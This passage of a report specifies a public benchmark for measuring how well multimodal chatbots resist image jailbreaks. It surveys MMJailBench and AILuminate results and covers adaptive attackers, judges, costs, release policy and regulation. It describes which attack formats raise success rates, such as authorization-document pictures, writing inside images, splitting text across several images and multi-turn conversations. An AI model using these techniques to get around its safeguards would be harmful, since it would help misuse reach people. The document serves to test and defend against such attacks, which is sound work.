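Outside researchers could run both kinds of test on Astra as a product, first sending it stored image attacks and then running an adaptive attacker with OpenAI's permission. Their results would include the effect of OpenAI's filters, while the text jailbreak scores in the card come from the model alone. Getting image scores comparable to those text scores would require OpenAI to run the tests itself or give outsiders access to Astra without its safeguards.

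## Specifying a public benchmark for image jailbreak resistance

A public benchmark could provide the image jailbreak results missing from OpenAI's card for Astra, and test every developer's chatbot on the same terms. Two existing benchmarks solve parts of the problem. MMJailBench separates the effect of a picture from that of the disguise around the request. AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares each system's answers with and without an attack. Neither currently includes an attacker that adapts to the chatbot's answers, so a new benchmark would have to add one.

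### MMJailBench: changing one factor at a time

Most image test sets join a harmful request, a disguise and a picture into one fixed item. If a chatbot complies with a request told as a story and illustrated with a staff badge, the tester can't tell whether the story or the badge made the difference. Wang and colleagues avoided this by combining every option for each factor with every option for the others:

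- 272 harmful requests in nine subject areas
- six framings: academic, system message, structured output, story, code and one called "safety paradox"
- five kinds of picture: a dangerous context, a scene from the task, a professional role, an identity credential and an authorization document
- two ways of delivering the instruction: typed, or written inside an image

This gives 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 prompts, and each of the 16 models answered every prompt once. The attack success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.0%. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own, so another judge should check its first-place result.

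To find out what the pictures added, Wang and colleagues also ran requests with no picture and with pictures unrelated to the task.

| Picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature photograph | 35.5% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% |
| Professional role | 43.6% |
| Scene from the task | 44.9% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorization document | 47.7% |

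Meaningless pictures raised the rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, while relevant ones raised it by 8 to 13 points. Writing the instruction inside an image lowered the rate from 50.7% to 40.6%. Models misread 4.1% of these images, and when Wang and colleagues excluded misreadings, the rate still fell, from 50.9% to 42.3%.

The averages obscure large differences between models. Success rates for typed and written instructions differed by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 but by only 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The variation between individual requests was even larger. Each request appears in 60 versions, and the success rates of the most and least effective requests against Sonnet 4.5 were 55 points apart. At least one request therefore worked in 33 or more of its 60 versions, even though the overall success rate against the model was 9%.

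However, the typed or written words in MMJailBench always contain the forbidden request, and the picture only adds context. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover a harmful photograph paired with a neutral question, the case in which Li and colleagues found refusals least reliable.

### AILuminate: the same prompts with and without an attack

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a two-stage test. The tester first sends each harmful prompt as it is, then applies known jailbreak techniques to the same prompt and sends it again. The resilience gap is the share of safe answers in the first stage minus the share in the second. A chatbot that answers safely 95% of the time without an attack and 80% with one has a gap of 15 percentage points.

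Version 0.5 has a text track with 1,200 prompts and an image track that uses the 400 prompts and 200 images from MSTS. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives results for 39 text systems but only five image systems. According to MLCommons, all 39 text systems did worse under attack, by an average of 19.8 points.

MSTS is an awkward base for an image jailbreak test because a successful attack on its prompts usually elicits encouragement rather than instructions. Leading models also rarely failed the original prompts, so the gap between such a model's failure rates with and without an attack nearly equals its failure rate under attack.

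The latest version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark covers text only. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 prompts in 11 harm categories and reported results for 11 attack techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one, a gap of 7.6 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

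Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreak, failed to understand the altered prompt, or answered in a form the judge couldn't decode. An image version would have the same uncertainty, and misread pictures would be another possible cause.

The gap can also mislead when reported alone. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content. A reader who saw only the gaps, 15.1 and −2.6 points, would think the models handled sexual content far better under attack, although they did slightly worse on it. The baselines can also rest on very few unsafe answers. With 24 prompts and eight models, the 1.6% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192.

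### The assumed attacker

A new benchmark should assume an attacker with an ordinary account, who can type messages, upload pictures, read the answers and start new conversations, but can't see the model's weights, its private reasoning or which filter blocked a request. It should also assume the attacker knows the published jailbreak techniques, since anyone can look them up.

Maple and colleagues limit their attacker to one message, which keeps the test simple but can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's resistance. Cisco tested 15 models with both single messages and conversations. The attack success rate was higher in conversations for GPT-5.4 (24.7%, compared with 2.7% for single messages) and Gemini 3 Pro (73.4%, compared with 18.1%), but 35 points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. Because the difference varies this much between models, no fixed correction could convert single-message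 results into conversation results.

The benchmark can allow both single-message and multi-message conversations by counting every message to the chatbot as one attempt. An attacker with 100 attempts could then hold 100 conversations of one message each, ten conversations of ten messages each, or a mix of the two, all with the same number of calls to the chatbot.

### Testing the product along its real path

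The main result should come from testing the product with its filters and tools switched on, because that is the system an ordinary attacker faces. If the developer grants access, a second result from the bare model would show how much protection remains once someone evades the filters.

Filters can greatly change a model's score. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) built a filter that has the model rewrite the text and images as a plain English request. If the model refuses the rewritten request, the filter blocks the original. Against two strong image attacks on GPT-4o, this filter cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, cut the success rate to 7% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 42%.

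Some products also let the model use image tools, for example to crop or mark up a picture. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier tool use affects later refusals. The model first solved a harmless visual puzzle with an image tool, then received one of 202 questions from MM-SafetyBench. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate was 36.1% when the question came first and 23.8% when it followed the puzzle.

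Tool use lowered the rate for all seven models in the study. It fell from 41.6% to 34.7% for Llama 4 Scout and from 45.0% to 21.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The content of the image the tool returned mattered little, as the rate was 26.2% with an unsafe-looking image and 25.7% with noise. An earlier text-only exchange didn't help, and the rate stayed between 35.6% and 38.1%.

This effect offers little defence, because an attacker can ask the harmful question first. It is a problem for measurement, because a tester who always ran a tool task first would report a lower success rate than the attacker could achieve. Tian and colleagues had the model use the tool on a separate puzzle, so their results don't show what happens when a product automatically crops the harmful picture. A benchmark needs to send its requests through the product's normal interface, record any tool calls, and let the attacker choose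 whether to start a new conversation.

### Harm categories weighted by severity

An unweighted score counts help with dodging a train fare as heavily as help with a weapon. A benchmark can avoid this by assigning each request a severity level before the test and publishing results by level.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a rating system for cybersecurity jailbreaks that could inform the levels. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system scores four properties from zero to three: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Added capability matters most. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

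Only part of this scheme suits a benchmark's severity weights. The weights can reflect how much harm an answer could cause and how much it adds to what a search engine provides. They should exclude ease of discovery, because the benchmark already measures it by counting attempts, and including it would count it twice.

Choosing which subjects to test involves a trade-off. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a text benchmark, concentrates on weapons, political violence and serious crime, where a single failure can have grave consequences. Maple and colleagues note that this narrow scope omits hate and self-harm, which a general-purpose chatbot is much more likely to encounter. A benchmark with severity levels can include both groups of subjects without treating them as equally severe.

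### What the image carries, and the text control

Each harmful request should appear in four presentations. For a request about getting into a cinema without a ticket, they could be:

- typed text: the user asks the question in words
- writing in an image: a photographed note contains the question, and the typed message is neutral
- harmful scene: a picture shows someone slipping in through an emergency exit, and the user asks how to do the same
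- harmless picture with text: an ordinary photograph shows the exit, and the user asks how to use it to see a film for free

The question in the last version would be harmless if it came with a photograph of a voucher. The typed version is the text control for the other three, and one run pairs it with a blank image. Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason to repeat a sample of requests with an authorization document attached.

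The number of images also matters. Broomfield and colleagues presented 500 harmful instructions as plain text, as writing in one image, and as the same writing split across several images. The table shows their results for writing on a white background.

| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
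| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Across all the image formats in the study, including coloured backgrounds and simple codes, the average rate was 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several. These models are obsolete, and the rates count even slight help in any of three runs. But the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that a test limited to single images could miss a weakness entirely. Splitting a sample of the written images into several pieces would be enough to detect such a weakness.

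### Fixed prompts, adaptive attackers and attempt budgets

In the fixed part, every chatbot receives the same prompts, once in each of the four presentations. In the adaptive part, an automated attacker gets the same number of attempts on each request in each presentation, and the benchmark reports the share of requests that succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts. For a sample of requests, the tester should also send the original prompt 100 times unchanged as a control.

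Some public trackers already report attempt budgets. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker gives prompt injection results within 15 attacks. These range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures the attacker's effort in money instead. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks on each model, assembled from more than 60 public techniques. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none after spending more than $14,200.

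A cost in dollars is easy to understand, but it probably depends on what the developer charges for each answer, so a model could look safer just because it is expensive. The number of attempts is a better main measure, with the dollar cost reported beside it. The announcement doesn't mention images.

### Held-out attackers

At least one attacker should be new to every developer whose model is tested. The benchmark should not test models used to write or tune the attacks.

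This rule is easy to break by accident. Maple and colleagues tried to exclude such models but discovered after the test that one they had tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, had generated the prompts for one technique. They had missed the match because the hosting service listed the tested copy under a slightly different name. They kept the results, calculated that the overlap could not change the model's grade, and plan to compare the underlying models instead of their names next time. People running a benchmark of commercial chatbots can't inspect the weights, so they would have to rely on developers to disclose which models have the same weights.

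### Judges checked against people

The judge in AILuminate's image track receives the typed prompt, a human-written description of the image, and the chatbot's answer, but not the image itself. Goel and colleagues chose this method because many models misunderstood the MSTS images. On prompts without an attack, the judge missed 5.5% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones. When the same underlying model judged text answers under attack, it missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%.

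A judge can work from written descriptions when the set of images is fixed. But an adaptive attacker may produce thousands of new images, too many for people to describe, so the judge would need to see the images themselves.

The error rates in version 1.0 show why the choice of answers for human review matters. In a set that people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. At that rate, it would flag 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.7% under attack. The labelled set must therefore differ from the benchmark's answers, perhaps because it contains fewer plain refusals, so its error rates can't be used to correct the published results.

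A new benchmark should instead choose answers for human labelling at random from its own results, separately for each chatbot and presentation. At least two people should label each answer. In version 1.0, nine people labelled 40 answers, but only one person labelled each of the other 819.

The benchmark must also count an attack as successful only if the chatbot gives forbidden help. Maple and colleagues score approval of the harmful act separately from practical assistance, and a high score on either usually makes an answer unsafe. An answer that enthusiastically approves of sneaking into a cinema but doesn't explain how would usually count as unsafe. Approval may be worth reporting separately, but it should not count toward the attack success rate.

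### Harmless look-alike requests

Each harmful request needs a harmless partner with a similar picture and wording. The harmless partner might be a photograph of a cinema's emergency exit with a question about what the sign above it means. Scale AI's Fortress pairs each of about 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart and reports the risk and over-refusal scores side by side.

Image tests need this check even more than text tests do. Broomfield and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in two of their unusual image formats. The low success rate of some image attacks against it may therefore be due more to the model rejecting the format than to it recognizing the harm.

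None of the existing MMJailBench or AILuminate versions meets the whole specification.

| | MMJailBench | AILuminate v0.5, image track | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Context only; the words contain the request | 200 images whose meaning depends on the text | None |
| Comparison | No picture and three meaningless pictures | Same image prompts without an attack | Same text prompts without an attack |
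| Attacks | Six fixed framings | Known techniques | 11 known techniques, one message each |
| Judge | GPT-5, also one of the tested models | A model that reads a description of the image | Several models, none of them tested |
| Harmless requests | None | None | None |

### The cost of one run

Suppose the benchmark has 200 harmful requests, four presentations and 100 attempts for each combination. One chatbot then has to answer up to

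200 × 4 × 100 = 80,000 messages.

This is nearly five times the 16,320 prompts in MMJailBench, and it counts only calls to the target. The attacker may also have to write 80,000 messages, the judge to read 80,000 answers and an image generator to make 60,000 pictures, which would bring the total to 300,000 model calls. At the rate in OpenAI's developer guide, Astra would use about 74 million tokens to process 60,000 pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as input.

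The fixed prompts and the harmless prompts add 800 messages each. Three extra checks, each with 50 requests, one presentation and 100 attempts, together add 15,000. The full run therefore needs up to 96,600 answers from each chatbot.

### A results sheet for an invented model

The figures below are for an imaginary chatbot tested as a product. The percentages for harmful requests are shares of the 200 requests, and the brackets show 95% intervals for the largest budget.

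| | Typed text | Writing in an image | Harmful scene | Harmless picture with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, one attempt | 1% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Adaptive attacker, one attempt | 2% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| Within 10 attempts | 9% | 12% | 24% | 19% |
| Within 100 attempts | 18% (13–24) | 22% (17–28) | 41% (34–48) | 33% (27–40) |
| Fixed images misread | – | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 4% | 11% | 6% |

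An attacker who uses pictures of harmful scenes and makes 100 attempts obtains forbidden help with 41% of harmful requests. With the typed version and the same number of attempts, the attacker obtains help with 18%, so the pictures account for 23 of the 41 percentage points. The developer could still average the first line and announce that the chatbot resists 96.5% of harmful requests.

The chatbot misread 8% of the harmful scenes, so some of its safe answers to them may have been accidental. The last line shows that it also refuses many more harmless requests when they come with a picture of this kind, so its developer can't fix the problem just by making it refuse more scenes.

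The next table divides the 82 successes with harmful scenes by severity.

| Severity | Requests | Successes within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Serious | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Moderate | 60 | 36 (60%) |

If a severe request counts four times as much as a moderate one and a serious request twice as much, the weighted rate is 33%. A second chatbot might also fail on 82 requests, of which 30 are severe, 40 serious and 12 moderate. Its unweighted rate would also be 41%, but its weighted rate would be 50%.

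The extra checks use harmful scenes for a random sample of 50 requests, with 100 attempts each.

| Check | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Usual attacker, from the main run | 20 (40%) |
| Same prompt repeated without changes | 9 (18%) |
| Held-out attacker | 26 (52%) |
| Usual attacker, filters switched off | 37 (74%) |

Repetition alone succeeds on nine requests, so the attacker's revisions roughly double the success rate. The held-out attacker succeeds on six more requests than the usual one. The developer may have trained against the usual attacker, but the difference could also be chance. Switching off the filters raises the success rate from 40% to 74%, so a business that used the model without them would have far less protection.

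The sheet should end with the judge's accuracy record. If people found that the judge wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless answers, it would produce about 620 false alarms over tens of thousands of answers, compared with 228 real successes in the main run. People would have to check all 848 flagged answers, and the attacker would have to resume its search whenever they rejected one.

### Cutting the cost

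The simplest way to reduce the number of messages is to stop attacking a request after its first confirmed success. In the example, this cuts the main run from 80,000 messages to about 62,000. The reduction is modest because requests that never succeed still use all their allotted messages, and it would be even smaller for a safer chatbot.

A two-stage design saves more messages. The attacker first makes ten attempts at each of the 200 requests in each of the four presentations, which takes 8,000 messages. It then makes 90 more attempts at a random quarter of the requests, again in each presentation, which takes another 18,000. The total is 26,000, about a third of the original, but the margin of error on the 41% figure doubles from about 7 to 14 percentage points. The quarter must be chosen at random within each severity level, because choosing the requests where the chatbot looked weakest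 in the first stage would exaggerate the final rate.

A benchmark that combines many factors can use fewer prompts by rotating the factors across requests instead of testing every combination on each one. MMJailBench has 60 versions of each request. Testers could shrink the set from 16,320 prompts to 2,720 by using only one of the six framings with each combination of picture and delivery, and changing the framing from request to request. They could still estimate the average effect of each factor but could no longer compare all six framings on the same request. Wang and colleagues offer a smaller configuration that samples across all the factors, along with a cheaper judge model.

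The pictures can also be smaller. By OpenAI's formula, an image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 307 tokens on Astra instead of 1,229. That size suits simple scenes, but the chatbot might misread small writing. Dropping the harmless requests, however, would save less than 1% of the full run.

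## Publishing and maintaining such a benchmark

A finished benchmark contains harmful requests, along with pictures and messages that got chatbots to fulfil them. Publishing everything lets other researchers check the results, but it also gives ready-made attacks to people who want to misuse chatbots. Developers may also train their models on the prompts, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that contain them.

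Publishing a benchmark's prompts lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts in one published set and found that several didn't clearly break OpenAI's policy. But a published attack may also work on chatbots that nobody has tested, since some of PHANTOM's stored attacks worked on models other than the ones used to create them.

Some parts of a benchmark are safer to publish than others. The scoring rules, the judge's instructions and the judge's error rates are of little use to an attacker. Many of the requests also reveal little, because anyone could think to ask how to sneak into a cinema. Attacks that still work are more sensitive, and the answers they obtained can be even more sensitive because they contain the forbidden help.

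### Four ways to release the prompts

MM-SafetyBench's questions date from 2023 and were released in full, so Tian and colleagues and the Fudan team could still use them to test new models three years later. Full release costs almost nothing and lets anyone look for errors. However, a model released in 2026 may have seen the questions in training, and no one can tell from its score alone whether it did.

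With a gated release, people must identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading the prompts. The Allen Institute for AI does this with WildJailbreak, a large set of text jailbreaks. A gate keeps out web scrapers, but it won't stop someone determined to misuse the prompts from accepting the conditions, or a careless user from posting a copy elsewhere.

An operator can also keep the main set of prompts private and publish a sample, as MLCommons does with its general AILuminate safety benchmark. The sample needs to be random, because reviewers can learn little about the rest from hand-picked examples. If they find no faulty prompts in a random sample of 40, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 7% of the set are faulty. Even a private set can leak, since testing a hosted chatbot means sending the prompts to its developer's servers.

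The most closed option is to publish only the results from a trusted tester. OpenAI's card for Astra, for example, includes prompt injection results from Gray Swan. Publishing only results exposes the fewest attacks, but without the attacks, readers can't investigate surprising results such as the two different success rates published for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For image jailbreaks, a private set with a random public sample is probably the best compromise. Before testing, the operator can publish a hash of each private file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Once prompts are no longer in use, the operator can release the less dangerous ones. Anyone can then confirm that they are unchanged and check how the operator scored them.

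### How OpenAI's tests wore out

A benchmark can no longer distinguish between models when nearly all of them get top scores. The models may have become safer, or they may have learned the benchmark's particular prompts.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that its recent models scored close to perfect on its standard test of disallowed requests and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. The company then added the harder Production Benchmarks. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI explains that these are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain undesired answers from past models. The tested model therefore has to recover from those answers.

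Hard prompts reveal weaknesses but don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use, so OpenAI runs a separate test with representative prompts. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

OpenAI's adaptation of StrongREJECT also became less able to distinguish between models. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI says it removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This makes the test more sensitive, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 prompts safely, and the tester then removes 800 that every model passes. The same model now answers 150 of the remaining 200 safely, so its score falls from 95% to 75%.

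A filter like this could explain why the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored so much lower on the test in November 2025 than in October, but only if OpenAI had applied it by November and removed more than three quarters of the prompts. The GPT-5.1 addendum mentions no such change.

By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. Their replacements use GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and one is already saturated. Astra scored 99.99% against users who tried to override higher-priority instructions. The score against instructions planted by third parties rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An automated attacker therefore doesn't guarantee that a test will stay difficult.

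Changes like these are one reason OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests later in September, it reran Astra on the new versions and recorded the change in a log. A public benchmark needs the same kind of log, including corrections to scores the operator got wrong.

### Replacing requests without losing the trend

OpenAI can draw new prompts from its users' conversations. An independent operator would have to find them elsewhere, for example in public contests, automated searches or conversations that users agree to share. Drawing the prompts from the failures of several companies' chatbots would avoid putting one company at a disadvantage.

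To keep results comparable from year to year, the operator can replace only half of the requests each year. The operator also needs a reference model whose weights it can store, because a developer may change or withdraw a hosted model. Testing the reference model on every version of the benchmark shows whether the new requests are harder. The reference model must not be one that the operator used to write the attacks.

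In this invented example, each column contains 100 requests, and each figure is the number that succeeded within 100 attempts. The attacker, judge and settings are the same in both years.

| | Requests used in both years | Only in year 1 | Only in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 62% | 75% |
| Chatbot released in year 1 | 40% | 42% | – |
| Chatbot released in year 2 | 24% | – | 42% |

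The overall rate for the two chatbots falls by 8 percentage points, from 41% to 33%. On the shared requests, it falls by 16 points. The overall fall is smaller because the new requests in year 2 are harder. The margin of error on the 16-point fall is about 13 points, so a much smaller shared set could miss a substantial improvement.

The operator can also use the table to check for leaked prompts. The newer chatbot beats the reference model by 36 points on the shared requests and by 33 on the new ones, so it seems to have improved generally. If its success rate on the new requests had been 65%, it would have led by only ten points on them, and the operator would have reason to suspect that it had been trained on the shared requests.

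Operators can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. This works less well for images, because people who repost a picture usually don't include the accompanying text.

### Paying for the tests and getting permission

The benchmark specified in the previous chapter needs up to 96,600 answers from each chatbot, and its operator must also pay for the attacker, the judge and human reviewers. Developers could pay a fee for each test, but an operator that depends on a few customers has a reason to please them. Public grants or a fund with many contributors would reduce this pressure. If developers do pay, the contract can require payment in advance and publication of the result, whatever it is.

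The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) could remove part of the cost. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models who sign the code commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the developer financially, so relying on one company's fees could disqualify a benchmark operator.

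Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically. Without that promise, automated attacks can get an evaluator's account suspended. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service, misusing users' data or endangering public safety. Signatories also agree not to train on the test prompts or answers without the evaluator's permission, which helps keep private test prompts private.

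These promises have gaps. The access rules are for assessing what the code calls systemic risks, so a developer could refuse to support a test involving petty crime. A model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, may be exempt. Because the chapter covers models and not the products built on them, testers might also need separate permission to attack a chatbot with its filters switched on. Signing is also voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only, but does not list Meta.

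### Telling developers about failures

Developers need time to fix a serious weakness before the operator publishes it. Samwald and colleagues say a signatory may delay or block an evaluator's publication for no more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. A longer delay must be exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The operator could adopt the same deadline for every developer, including those that haven't signed.

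Reporting a failure to the chatbot's developer can also reveal the prompt that caused it, and the developer might then block that one picture without fixing the broader weakness. If the failure came from the adaptive part of the benchmark, the operator can share the full conversation, because the attacker can write new ones. If it came from the fixed private set, the operator can describe only the subject and type of image, or disclose the prompt and then retire it. The operator should report an attack that works on several companies' chatbots to all of them at once.

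The published score should be the one from before the fix. A retest can appear beside it with its own date, as long as it includes new attacks on the same weakness.

### Illegal and disturbing images

A new benchmark should leave out images of child sexual exploitation, as MSTS does. Text tests like Anthropic's on child safety can cover part of the subject. The results should list the subject as untested with images, so that readers don't mistake the gap for a good score.

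For other subjects, the operator can replace a disturbing photograph with a staged scene, a drawing or a picture of writing. Staged scenes avoid showing real victims. Because these replacements may change how often models refuse, the operator should report their scores separately. Before testing, the operator has to check the law where its staff and reviewers work and where it sends the images, since uploading a picture to a hosted chatbot may send it to another country.

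An automated attacker also generates pictures that nobody has seen in advance. A filter can screen each one before the system stores it or sends it to the target. For sexual subjects, it is safer to switch off image generation and use a small set of reviewed pictures.

Reviewers face the same material repeatedly, and at least two people must label each answer. Software can reduce what they see by showing the chatbot's reply first and keeping the picture blurred, since reviewers can usually label a plain refusal without the picture and need it only for answers such as "yes". Operators can also let reviewers decline particular subjects, limit the hours they spend on disturbing images, and offer counselling. Reviewers who stop early should still be paid for the work they have done.

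### What EU and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the drafters' statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code of practice that contains this chapter is one way to show compliance with the extra duties, and developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

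The chapter requires signatories to test their models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". It names four such risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Safeguards must withstand jailbreaking, and signatories must test whether they do. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the models, with some exceptions.

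Samwald and colleagues list the ability to process text, images, audio and video among the possible sources of systemic risk, but the chapter does not separately require an image jailbreak test. If a photograph of laboratory equipment could help someone obtain forbidden advice about a biological weapon, a developer would struggle to argue that a text-only test was enough. The duty to test with images is much less clear for hate or self-harm, which are not among the four named risks.

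Signatories send the full results to the EU's AI Office, with an explanation of how they ran and scored each test and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Even if all five samples were sound, up to about 45% of the test could still be faulty, although the AI Office may ask for more. Signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore comply without publishing a separate image score.

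The Commission has begun to check compliance. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, including some about independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, and the Commission could use a review to add a more explicit requirement for images.

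California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is mainly a reporting law. *California § 22757.12* (2025), as published by Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. Large developers, which according to ZwillGen are those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise those assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, and developers may redact it to protect trade secrets or public safety.

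This section of the law doesn't mention images or jailbreaks or prescribe any particular test. It requires developers to list a model's "modalities of output" but not the kinds of input it accepts, so the developer of a chatbot that reads photographs and answers in writing could list only text.
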